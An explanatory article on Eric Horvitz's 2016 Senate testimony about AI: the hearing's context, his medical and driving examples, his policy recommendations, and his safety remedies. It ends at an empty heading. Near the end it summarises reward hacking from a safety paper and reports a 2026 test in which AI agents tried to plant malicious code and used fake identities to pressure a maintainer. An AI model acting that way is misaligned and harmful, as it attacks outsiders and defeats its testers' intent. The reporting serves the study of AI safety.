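# Eric Horvitz's Testimony at the 2016 Senate Hearing "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"

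## What was the 2016 hearing, and why was Eric Horvitz called?

On 30 November 2016, a United States Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Four witnesses spoke to senators about the state of the technology, its uses and dangers, and what the federal government should do about it. One was Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist with a medical degree who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington. He submitted a 15-page written statement and then answered questions in person.

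The Senate authorized the hearing for 2:30 p.m. in room 253 of the Russell Senate Office Building, according to the Congressional Record's *Authority for Committees to Meet* (2016). It was held by the Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness, part of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Space, Science, and Competitiveness*, the subcommittee's responsibilities included oversight of the National Science Foundation, NASA, the federal standards institute and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Those bodies fund or steer much of America's civilian research, so the witnesses were addressing senators with influence over it, although other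 committees set the yearly budgets.

### What a hearing produces

Members of Congress use hearings to gather information for future bills or to check on the agencies they oversee. A hearing does not make law. Each witness submits a written statement, and The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reported that the witnesses at this hearing did so before they appeared. At the hearing, a witness typically gives a short spoken summary and takes questions. The government later prints the transcript and submitted documents in one official volume, which for this hearing is the Senate Commerce Committee's *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017).

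It matters whether a quotation comes from the written statement or the spoken testimony. Horvitz could choose every word of the written statement and add footnotes, but he answered questions on the spot, and reporters often paraphrased his answers. For example, he noted in the written statement that people had expressed fears about AI systems altering themselves, and he treated those fears as a topic for research. Route Fifty (2016), a news outlet for state and local government, reported that in his spoken remarks he called for answers to "basic ethical questions", such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming. That may be a fair paraphrase of what he said, but it differs from what he wrote.

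### The occasion, and Cruz's case

In its announcement, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), the Senate Commerce Committee cited *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had released on 12 October 2016. According to the announcement, the report made 23 policy recommendations, and a companion plan set priorities for federally funded AI research. The hearing took place three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidency, when the administration behind those recommendations had about seven weeks left in office.

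In his opening statement, Cruz argued from economic growth and foreign competition and did not mention the report. The full text appears in the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. He said AI belonged in a line with the Industrial Revolution, Henry Ford's assembly line, aviation and the Internet. He cited a forecast by the consulting firm Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035 and raise labor productivity by up to 40 percent, and one by the market research firm Forrester that investment in AI would grow by more than 300 percent in a single year. He warned that if the United States ceded leadership to "China, Russia and other foreign governments", it would fall behind technologically and perhaps put its national security at risk.

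The evidence under this was thin. Both figures were forecasts by firms that sell advice to business, and Cruz gave no account of how either firm had arrived at its number. For China he quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article about the mood in the country's Internet industry. For Russia he offered nothing. A better case for the competitive worry came from one of the witnesses, Greg Brockman of OpenAI. In his written statement Brockman pointed out that Chinese teams had that year won the top categories of an image recognition contest led from Stanford University, and that South Korea had declared a billion-dollar AI fund. (He also repeated the Accenture forecast.)

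### Was it the first?

Cruz said at the hearing, "This is the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence." In a press release, his office described it more narrowly as the first hearing "focused solely on artificial intelligence", a claim that is much easier to defend.

Six months earlier, on 25 May 2016, the Joint Economic Committee, which has members from both chambers of Congress, had held a hearing on robots and automation. Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified about AI systems, deep learning and machine learning that could beat people at their own games. He expected such technology to add to the pressure on middle-class jobs. Peters spoke about self-driving cars and the people who drive for a living. Cruz was also a member of the committee, but its *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016) does not list him among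 the senators present.

So Congress had already heard expert testimony about AI, and at least one of the two senators leading the November hearing had been there. The May hearing was about work and wages, though, so it was not a hearing on AI in the sense that Cruz's was. At the time, Route Fifty wrote only that the November session "was billed as" the first, and the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computer science departments and laboratories, reported in *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* that Cruz "thought" it was. Nobody backed the claim with a search of earlier Congresses, so the evidence supports little more than saying the hearing was billed as the first.

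Cruz also predicted, correctly, that it would not be the last. Another subcommittee of the same committee held a hearing on machine learning on 12 December 2017 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Digital Decision-Making*, 2019). In May 2025 the full committee heard from the heads of OpenAI and other companies, and from Microsoft's president, about winning an "AI race" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

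### Five invitations, four witnesses

The committee announced five witnesses and added that the list could change. It did. The fifth name was Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center. He is missing from the official list of people who testified, in the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2016), and from the CRA's same-day account. Cruz's press release still names him, but only among those whom the senator had "invited". None of these accounts explains his absence. The four who did testify were:

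- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.
- Andrew Moore, dean of the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University and a former Google vice president responsible for machine learning.
- Greg Brockman, cofounder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, at that time a non-profit research company about a year old.
- Steve Chien, who led work on AI for spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Without Futreal, the panel had no medical researcher from a hospital. As the only witness with a medical degree, Horvitz was well placed to discuss medicine.

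### Horvitz's work and his two roles

Horvitz earned a PhD and an MD at Stanford. According to his Partnership on AI biography, he researches computing systems that learn from data and can "perceive, reason, and decide". He had been president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and had served on advisory committees for the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency.

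Much of this work is about decision-making under uncertainty, or how to act well when some facts are unknown. In the standard method, a model estimates the probability of each outcome. The system then weights how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability and picks the action with the best expected result. For example, a hospital may have to decide which patients should get extra care after they go home. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of returning to hospital, extra care would halve that chance, and a return costs $10,000 (these numbers are invented). Extra care then saves 0.20 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $1,000 in expectation, and the hospital should provide it if it costs less than that. For a patient with a 2% chance of returning, the expected saving is only $100. Horvitz coauthored a 2014 paper on this kind of decision for patients with heart failure. In 2003 he had applied similar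 reasoning to office software, asking when a message is valuable enough to justify interrupting the user.

The written statement draws heavily on this research. Of its first 37 footnotes, 14 cite talks Horvitz gave or papers he helped write. This is natural for an expert witness, but it means the statement is partly an account of his own research program, and another AI researcher would have described the field somewhat differently.

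The committee did not say why it chose him, but his background suggests likely reasons. Two of those footnotes refer to talks he gave in June 2016 at two meetings, one on AI for social good and one on safety and control. The White House science office, which published the October report, co-organized both meetings. He had also helped to found AI100, an endowed series of periodic studies based at Stanford, and was interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded earlier in 2016 to work on the social effects of AI.

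The committee's announcement listed Horvitz first as "Interim Co-Chair, Partnership on Artificial Intelligence" and then gave his job at Microsoft. Route Fifty introduced him in the same order. But at the start of his written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Horvitz mentioned the Partnership and then wrote, "I am speaking today in my role at Microsoft." The Congressional Record lists him under Microsoft alone.

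A reader who misses that sentence could easily mistake the statement for the considered view of a body with a public purpose. Horvitz had welcomed people from ethics, law and public policy into the Partnership, and a later list of its board has seven members from technology companies and six from elsewhere, including one from the American Civil Liberties Union. But none of those people endorsed the testimony. It came from an employee of a company that sold AI products, and he named several of them, including speech translation in Skype and Microsoft's Cognitive Services for software developers. His recommendations, including more public research money and standards that do not "impede innovation", suited Microsoft well, though they may still be good advice. Horvitz also named products from Google and Tesla, and he gave sources for most of his medical and safety claims, so a reader can check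 those independently. He gave no such sources for his policy judgments, so his employer matters when weighing them.

### What he meant by AI

Horvitz defined AI as a group of disciplines within computer science that aim to understand the mechanisms behind thought and intelligent behavior, and to build them into machines "that can deliver value to people and society". Moore (2016) gave senators nearly the same definition, in quotation marks and without the closing words about value. The wording they share closely follows the AAAI's description of its own mission. Horvitz added the part about value, which describes a hope for the field more than the field itself, since a machine that harms people can be just as much an AI system.

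He also offered a simpler definition from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth College summer workshop that started the field. The aim was "to solve the kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Because of the word "now", a problem no longer fits the definition once machines solve it routinely. Horvitz did not want such solved problems to be overlooked. His examples of AI included the route planning in navigation systems, which goes back to an algorithm published in 1968, and the machines that have read handwritten addresses for the U.S. Postal Service since the 1990s. Successors of those machines sort more than 25 billion letters a year.

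These examples support Horvitz's argument that AI has produced a steady stream of small improvements. He wrote that famous victories, such as that of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion, leave the mistaken impression that AI advances in large jumps. Cruz's opening statement illustrates this impression, since he listed Deep Blue, whose victory was then 19 years old, among the "more recent breakthroughs".

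### The inflection point

Yet Horvitz also wrote that, over the previous decade, there had been an "inflection" in the rate at which people developed AI applications and put them to use. He gave three main causes. Commerce, science and entertainment had moved online and produced huge quantities of data, which had become cheap to store. Computing power had grown dramatically, and the methods for learning and reasoning had improved.

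In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rules. To build a program that recognizes cats, an engineer collects thousands of photographs labeled "cat" or "not cat" and runs an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The program succeeds if it then labels new photographs correctly. Data matters so much because a program trained on few or unrepresentative examples learns a poor rule.

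A neural network is one kind of program that can learn in this way. It consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant that the network also learns. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the final answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. A *deep* neural network has many layers, so later layers can build on patterns found by earlier ones, such as by combining edges in a photograph into shapes. Horvitz traced the idea back to the 1950s and warned that the networks only loosely resemble a brain. He said the new development was the discovery "seven years ago" that deep networks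 could be surprisingly accurate if they had enough data.

That puts the turning point in about 2009. Brockman put it in 2012, when a neural network won ImageNet, a large image recognition contest, and, he wrote, "kickstarted the current AI boom". Horvitz was probably thinking of speech recognition, where researchers at his own laboratory were among the first to get good results from deep networks. Moore spoke of two breakthroughs in the last five years, deep learning and the growth of data. They all gave neural networks a large role, and their accounts are compatible. But Horvitz gave no measurement of the acceleration he described, and only he gave a comparable role to methods for reasoning under uncertainty, the subject on which he had built his career.

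The witnesses differed more over where the new methods were leading. Horvitz presented deep networks as a way to improve particular services, such as speech recognition, translation and driver assistance, and he hoped that engineers would combine such abilities. Moore wrote that deep learning could take the field beyond narrow AI, which does one specific task, toward general AI, which he described as a platform for "a wide range of complex tasks" and for responding in complex environments. Brockman told the senators that the move from narrow to general systems was already under way.

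## What benefits did Horvitz describe, and what did he ask the government to do?

Horvitz made his case for AI mainly with two examples, healthcare and driving. He wanted people to build what he called pipelines from data to predictions to decisions. A pipeline starts with records of past cases and how they turned out. A machine learning program uses these records to estimate how likely each outcome is in a new case. The last step uses the expected-cost reasoning from Horvitz's own research to recommend what to do. He thought such pipelines could also help run the power grid and tailor teaching to each student.

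### Hospital readmissions

Horvitz's most detailed example was patients who have to return to hospital soon after leaving. He cited a 2009 study of Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. About 20% of the patients hospitalized in 2004 were back within 30 days of leaving, and he put the cost of these returns at $17.4 billion for that year.

As evidence that AI could help, Horvitz cited a paper he had coauthored, *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* (Bayati, Braverman and colleagues, 2014). The paper gives a smaller figure for the money at stake. An official advisory commission had told Congress in 2007 that Medicare spent up to $12 billion a year on potentially preventable readmissions. Better follow-up could avoid only those readmissions.

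The researchers used the records of Medicare patients with heart failure at one large hospital in the Washington, D.C. area. They built the model from 793 visits and tested it on 379 later ones. For each visit they had 3,388 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a lab result was high or whether the patient had been admitted in the past six months. With so many facts and so few visits, a program can easily pick up coincidences that will not recur, so the researchers used a technique that discards the less useful facts, leaving 253. The resulting model estimated each patient's probability of returning within 30 days.

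The model was only moderately accurate. Given one randomly chosen patient who returned and one who did not, it gave the higher risk to the patient who returned about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. LACE, a simple score that staff can work out by hand, did so 59% of the time. One likely reason for the errors is that almost half of the returning patients in the test group went to other hospitals, whose records the researchers mostly lacked.

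The next step was to decide who should get extra care, such as home visits and follow-up calls. Let p be a patient's probability of returning, C the cost of a readmission, e the fraction of readmissions that the extra care prevents, and c the cost of that care. The hospital should provide the care if its expected saving exceeds its cost:

p × e × C > c, or equivalently p > c / (e × C)

The average readmission in the study cost $13,679. If extra care costs $1,300 per patient and prevents 35% of readmissions, only patients whose risk of readmission is above 1,300 / (0.35 × 13,679), or about 27%, should get it.

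The table shows Bayati and colleagues' calculations for the 379 test visits, assuming that the care prevents 35% of readmissions. The savings are percentages of total readmission costs, which were about $1.29 million.

| Cost of care per patient | Net saving if everyone gets it | Net saving if the model selects patients | Readmissions prevented if the model selects patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 26.2% | 26.2% | 35.0% |
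| $800 | 11.5% | 13.2% | 31.4% |
| $1,300 | −3.2% | 3.8% | 18.2% |
| $1,800 | −17.8% | 0.8% | 7.3% |

The model is useful when the cost of the care is in the middle of the range. A hospital should give cheap care to everyone, which requires no model, and very expensive care to hardly anyone. When the care costs $1,300, using the model turns a loss into a saving of about $49,000, whereas selecting patients with LACE saves only 0.5%.

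Bayati and colleagues calculated these savings from the visits, readmissions and hospital costs they observed, and from a price and an effectiveness they assumed for the extra care. No patient in the study received extra care because of the model, so nobody observed any actual savings. The researchers also assumed that the care reduces every patient's risk by the same fraction. If the patients at highest risk are too ill for a follow-up call to make much difference, the real savings would be smaller. The researchers wrote that a randomized experiment would be a more rigorous test.

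Horvitz wrote that such methods "could be used" to direct programs, but did not claim that they had already cut readmissions. Researchers were still studying whether they would years later. *Machine Learning Model for Readmission Prediction of Patients With Heart Failure*, for example, describes a planned study of how such a model would affect care in practice.

Scaling up the result from one hospital to the whole country would also be a mistake. In February 2026 Horvitz told an audience at Stanford that a medical model trained at one hospital often fails at another, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). Each hospital would have to test a model on its own patients, and a small hospital may have too few to do this well.

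### Deaths from medical error

Horvitz also proposed AI as a "safety net" that would remind hospital staff of missed steps and flag unusual treatment. He cited two estimates of how many Americans die each year from preventable errors in hospitals. John James estimated over 400,000 in 2013, and *Medical error* (Makary and Daniel, 2016) estimated over 250,000. Horvitz put the toll at "nearly 1,000 citizens per day" and wrote that AI systems for catching errors could reduce it significantly.

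Both estimates are probably far too high. They work out to about 1,100 and 685 deaths a day, so "nearly 1,000", which is a little above their midpoint, is a fair enough summary.

Seven weeks before the hearing, Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016) pointed out in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* that Makary and Daniel had collected no new data. They had averaged four earlier estimates, and James had relied on mostly the same sources. Three of the four came from small reviews of patient records, which found 14, 12 and 9 deaths. Those reviews were looking for harm of any kind and had no stated method for judging whether an error had caused a death. For example, a patient dying of sepsis might get a rash from the wrong antibiotic and die of organ failure a week after doctors change the drug. The error probably did not cause that death. The fourth estimate came from a company that sells hospital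 ratings, and it implied that more than half of all deaths in American hospitals were preventable.

When researchers instead ask doctors to review deaths and judge which were avoidable, the doctors typically identify 1% to 3%. The largest such study found 3.6%. About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so 3.6% would mean roughly 25,000 preventable deaths a year, or about 70 a day.

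Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical error data suggesting 200k preventable deaths per year imperfect, but actionable* described an article in the *Journal of Patient Safety* arguing that even the high estimates were too low. Shojania and Dixon-Woods conceded that reviews of records can miss wrong diagnoses, and Shojania had earlier estimated that about 5% of hospital deaths involved a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome. A later review by Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues at Yale supported the lower figures, but it pooled studies from Canada and Europe and extrapolated to the United States, as Medical Xpress' *Estimates of preventable hospital deaths are too high, new study shows* (2020) noted.

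The lower figures seem better supported, because they come from studies that set out to measure preventable deaths. If errors kill about 25,000 people a year, AI would have to prevent most of those deaths to save the "tens of thousands of patients per year" that Horvitz said it could. He cited no trial in which AI had prevented any.

### Driving

Horvitz wrote that more than 30,000 people died on American roads each year, or nearly 100 a day. That is consistent with the 2015 toll of about 35,000, or 96 a day. The toll rose to more than 43,000 in 2021 and was still about 39,000 in 2024.

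He then cited a 2012 study in which Kristofer Kusano and Hampton Gabler estimated that collision warnings, assisted braking and automatic braking could together cut serious injuries in rear-end collisions by nearly 50%. This was another modeled result, based on simulations of how real crashes would have gone if the cars had had the technology. They estimated a reduction of 29% to 50% for drivers wearing seat belts, depending on how many of the three features the car had, so Horvitz quoted the top of the range.

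Halving serious injuries in rear-end collisions would also prevent far fewer than half of all serious road injuries. Horvitz wrote that failures to stop account for nearly 20% of accidents. If they caused the same share of serious injuries, halving those injuries would reduce the total by about 10%. He put the total at 300,000 to 400,000 a year, so this would prevent 30,000 to 40,000 serious injuries annually. That would be a large benefit, but it would take several years to reach the "hundreds of thousands" of avoided injuries he mentioned. He also hoped that driver assistance would save hundreds of thousands of lives worldwide, and gave no source for this. Most road deaths happen in poorer countries, where cars with such equipment are less common.

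Automatic braking first spread through a voluntary agreement. In March 2016, before the hearing, 20 carmakers promised to make it standard on nearly all their new cars by 2022. In 2024 the federal road safety agency issued a binding rule with tougher tests, including braking for pedestrians. As issued, the rule takes effect in September 2029, almost 13 years after Horvitz testified. The carmakers' main trade group challenged it in court in January 2025.

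Horvitz also expected automated cars to make roads safer, and there is now some evidence on this. Kusano later joined Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In 2025 he and his colleagues there reported that in 56.7 million miles of driving, the company's cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, although it comes from the company. We can't learn much from it about deaths, because American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one over that distance even with human drivers.

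### AI that complements people

Horvitz listed seven directions for research, putting collaboration between people and AI first. Three were about learning: finding causes in data, learning without labels written by people, and learning physical skills through trial and error. Another was combining abilities such as vision and language in one system, and the other two were better hardware and tools for developers.

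The readmissions research shows why he cared about causes. In a related study, Bayati and colleagues found that a *negative* cocaine test raised a patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital. Doctors tended to order the test only when they suspected drug abuse, so the order itself was informative. This association is useful for prediction, but a hospital would not reduce its readmissions if it stopped testing for cocaine. A program that learns only associations cannot distinguish what predicts readmission from what causes it.

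Horvitz wanted AI systems that "complement and extend human abilities". He imagined people and machines taking turns at a problem, with the machine working out what the person was trying to do and compensating for human blind spots. For example, it might remind someone of something they were about to forget, but only if the reminder was worth the interruption. He wrote that pathologists who worked with machine vision were significantly more accurate at detecting the spread of cancer.

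Whether AI complements people or replaces them also depends on what employers and customers choose to buy, which Horvitz's research agenda did not address. He still holds that AI should complement people, but he has become more worried. In an October 2025 talk at MIT, reported in The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025), he expressed concern that AI was weakening people's agency and creativity. He argued that a tool that suggests changes to an essay you have written empowers you, while a tool that writes the whole essay does the opposite.

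### The six recommendations

The written statement ends with six requests:

1. Public money for AI research, some of it coordinated with industry.
2. Research that joins AI with law, policy, psychology, economics and ethics, to understand and monitor its effects on society.
3. Easy access for citizens and researchers to government datasets, where privacy and security allow.
4. Joint work by governments, industry and civil society on ethical guidelines, which might later become "more formal industry standards".
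5. Privacy policies that protect people "without limiting innovation".
6. Training for jobs in science and technology, and retraining for people already at work.

These are modest requests. Horvitz did not say how much money the research needed or which agency should spend it. He did not ask for a regulator or a binding safety rule. The fourth item comes closest to such a rule, but he wrote only that standards "may make sense" as experience grows, and he wanted them to reflect consensus and not impede innovation. Taken literally, the consensus requirement would let any company block a standard by disagreeing with it.

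The fifth has a similar problem. Most privacy rules restrict how data can be used, and that will sometimes block a useful product. As a partial answer, Horvitz said governments should encourage techniques for analyzing large datasets without revealing who is in them. These techniques reduce the conflict between privacy and innovation, but a legislator would still have to decide what to do where it remains.

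### What Congress did next

Congress later acted on several of these subjects. The OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019, required federal agencies to publish their data in machine-readable form by default, with exceptions for privacy and security. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, set up coordination of federal AI research, including research on ethics and social effects, and authorized billions of dollars for it. It also called for a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, similar to Horvitz's fourth request. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized large funding increases for the National Science Foundation, but Congress then appropriated less than it had authorized.

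There is little reason to credit the testimony for any of this. Members of Congress had introduced the open data bill in April 2016, seven months before the hearing, and the White House had called for more AI research that October. Horvitz had better opportunities for influence later. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Eric Horvitz, MD, PhD*, he served on the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, and on the President's council of science advisers. The 2021 law also began planning for a national pool of computing power and data for researchers. Horvitz announced Microsoft's contribution to a pilot version in January 2024, according to Microsoft's list of his posts.

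### His later views on regulation

In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with President Trump's support. Horvitz's view was that regulation "can speed us up done properly", and that guidance and controls are part of advancing the field. *The Guardian* wrongly reported that he had said the ban would "hold us back", and corrected the story on 24 June. In the corrected version, *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*, he uses that phrase to describe what opponents of regulation say.

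He spoke more warmly about regulation here than in 2016, when he mentioned innovation mostly as something that standards must not harm. This is not a clear reversal, because "done properly" could imply the same condition, and he did not say which rules would meet it. He also took no position on the ban in the remarks that the newspaper quoted. Microsoft told *The Guardian* that it wanted federal law to override state law on the safety of the most advanced models, while leaving states free to act in their traditional areas.

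The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that the ban failed because of how its drafters had fitted it into a budget bill, so the vote exaggerated the opposition to it. Cruz, who had chaired the 2016 hearing, promised to bring the ban back. He also introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Congress had stalled on federal regulation while the states went ahead with their own.

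Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has gone further than Horvitz did in 2016. In May 2023 he called for a federal agency to regulate AI (Kahn, 2023, *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. models need government regulation*). In October 2026 he called for global regulation with an "emergency brake" (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). These are the company's positions, and Horvitz may not share them.

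Horvitz's clearest departure from his 2016 advice was to support a binding safety rule in biology. His team had used AI to redesign toxins and found that software for screening DNA orders marked the new versions as safe. In Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026), he pointed out that most such screening was still voluntary and uneven, and backed a Senate bill that would make it mandatory, with enforcement. The screening duty would fall on companies that sell synthetic DNA, not on companies that build AI models, such as Microsoft.

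## Which risks did he describe, and what remedies did he propose?

Horvitz gave about four of his 15 pages to what he called challenges. Apart from jobs, these were safety, the ethics of autonomous decisions, bias, manipulation, privacy and cybersecurity. He went into the most technical detail on safety. He expected AI to become more common in safety-critical systems such as cars and trucks, surgical assistants, commercial aircraft and weapons.

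### Four sources of harm

He listed four things that could go wrong in such systems:

1. A system that learns and reasons may take costly actions that nobody intended.
2. An attacker may corrupt one or more of its components.
3. There may be problems with "actions that are not considered by the system". He did not explain the phrase. It probably covers a system whose model of the world leaves out an effect of its own behavior, such as a warehouse robot that takes the shortest route and ignores the people who have to jump out of its way.
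4. A system may alter its own workings.

Horvitz mentioned the fourth risk only as something other people feared. He proposed no remedy specifically for it, though he addressed long-term danger in his spoken answers. Self-modification matters for safety because a test or proof covers only the version of a system that engineers checked. A mild form of self-modification is already normal, since any system that keeps learning after release changes its own parameters.

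On the risk of unintended actions, he cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published that summer (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. It divides the subject into five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
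| Side effects | The goal leaves out other things people care about | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The robot can score well without doing the job | It disables its own vision and so finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot afford to check every decision | It throws out a phone as if it were a candy wrapper |
| Safe exploration | An experiment does serious damage | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
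| Distributional shift | The surroundings differ from those in training | It uses office methods on a factory floor |

Side effects are hard to prevent because a designer can penalize a robot for breaking vases but can't list everything else it might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalizing change in general. If the penalty depends on how much the room differs from its starting state, the robot will also resist changes that people make. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is difficult to define. For example, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

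*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called these ideas preliminary and argued that researchers could discuss accidents more productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines. Horvitz's safety passage has the same practical emphasis. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems to real cases and focused on aspects that existing frameworks neglect.

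### Verification and safety margins

One remedy Horvitz described was verification, which means proving that a system will stay within stated limits. Engineers can do this before release by showing that no input their model allows will lead to a forbidden state, such as a surgical arm leaving the area of the operation. They can also add a monitor that checks each command as the system runs and blocks any that would break a limit. Either way, somebody has to state the limits precisely, and a robot that satisfies all of them can still do damage that nobody thought to rule out, such as breaking a vase.

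He also pointed to control theory, the mathematics of steering machines such as aircraft and engines. Because sensors are imperfect, a controller usually can't be certain that its next action is safe, but it can keep the probability of failure below a level that engineers have chosen. Horvitz cited a 2016 conference paper on this by Dorsa Sadigh of Berkeley and Ashish Kapoor, who worked at Horvitz's own laboratory. In an earlier version, Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, proposed a language for writing safety rules in this form:

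P(the safety condition holds) > 1 − ε

Here ε is the probability of failure that the engineers tolerate. At each step the controller updates its estimates from new sensor readings, then picks the actions that best meet its objective among those that satisfy the rules. Sadigh and Kapoor tried this on a model of a four-rotor drone that had to take off, pass under a ceiling and land. The drone had to estimate the ceiling's position from points sensed around its body, and stay in the region it estimated to be safe with at least 95% probability. Each step took less than 2 seconds to compute, but a car at 100 km/h travels about 55 m in 2 seconds.

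The following illustration uses invented numbers. A car must stay at least 2 m from an obstacle. The errors of its distance sensor follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the engineers tolerate a 1% chance of being too close. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time. The car must therefore keep a measured distance of at least

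2 + 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 3.2 m

With a better sensor, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, about 2.2 m would be enough. The method makes the car keep further away when there is more uncertainty.

But the 1% figure holds only if the error model is right. Suppose fog doubles the standard deviation to 1 m while the software still assumes 0.5 m. A car that measures 3.2 m then has about a 12% chance of being too close. If instead the sensor has come loose and reads 1 m too far, the chance is about 34%. And if the sensor does not detect a glass barrier at all, the car has no measurement to add a margin to. Horvitz acknowledged this limit when he wrote that such methods guarantee safety "given that assumptions and learnings about the world hold", which they sometimes won't in the open world.

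He did not mention that the tolerated probability in Sadigh and Kapoor's rules applies to each moment separately. If a car with a 1% limit stayed exactly at its margin for 100 readings with independent errors, the chance of its being too close at least once would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Errors in successive readings tend to be similar, so the real figure would usually be lower, but a 1% limit per moment is still much weaker than a 1% limit per trip. A legislator who read "a specified tolerated probability of failure" in the written statement would need to ask what period it covers.

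This line of research has continued, and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites the 2016 paper among earlier work on safe control.

### When the system meets something new

Horvitz explained the open world in a footnote. Developers test a system in a closed world of scenarios they have chosen, then release it into a world containing situations they did not model. The worst of these are unknown unknowns, where the system fails without predicting that it might. For example, a program trained to label every object as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian must give one of those labels to a loose horse, and it may do so with high confidence. Amodei and colleagues similarly worried about "silent" errors on unfamiliar inputs.

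Horvitz wrote that researchers were working on systems that respond appropriately to such situations, but he described no method. A system could, for example, estimate how much its current input differs from its training data, and slow down or ask for help when the difference is large. This is useful if the difference shows up in something the system measures, but it would not help with the glass barrier.

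Failsafe design, which Horvitz borrowed from other areas of engineering, requires less foresight. Engineers design the machine so that a failure leaves it in a harmless state. On many trains, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. The engineers need to know which state is harmless, but they do not need to predict what will burst the hose. The harmless state is easy to identify for a train but harder for a car in fast traffic, where an abrupt stop can cause a crash.

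His last technical remedy concerned systems that people and machines control jointly. If a car drives itself for an hour and then hands control back, the driver may need several seconds to work out what is happening. Horvitz wanted systems to take account of where a person's attention is, explain their conclusions, and make sure the person understands the situation when control changes hands. This is sensible, but it conflicts with using the human as an emergency backup, because an emergency may leave no time for an explanation.

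He added that "best practices may be needed" for testing, running trials and reporting when developers release new technology into the open world. He did not say who should write them or what should happen to a company that ignored them.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an open-world failure of its own while measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it gave the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, and on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reported 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, described in Dunton's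 *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026), agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

Much of this fits Horvitz's account, since the actions were harmful and unintended, and the testers had not anticipated them. Cyber Daily reported that the testers had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which AISI said pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. The testers had also assumed they did not need to tell the models to avoid social engineering (tricking or pressuring people).

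The incident differs from Horvitz's account in two ways. He described testing as a closed world that comes before the open one, but this test took place on the open internet, so an error could reach strangers. He also traced unknown unknowns to gaps in a system's "perceptions and understandings". In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, AISI examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack and instead classed the conduct as a failure of alignment, which means that a model's aims do not match those of the people responsible for it. Horvitz discussed alignment separately, under the ethics of autonomous decisions.

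### Values in autonomous decisions

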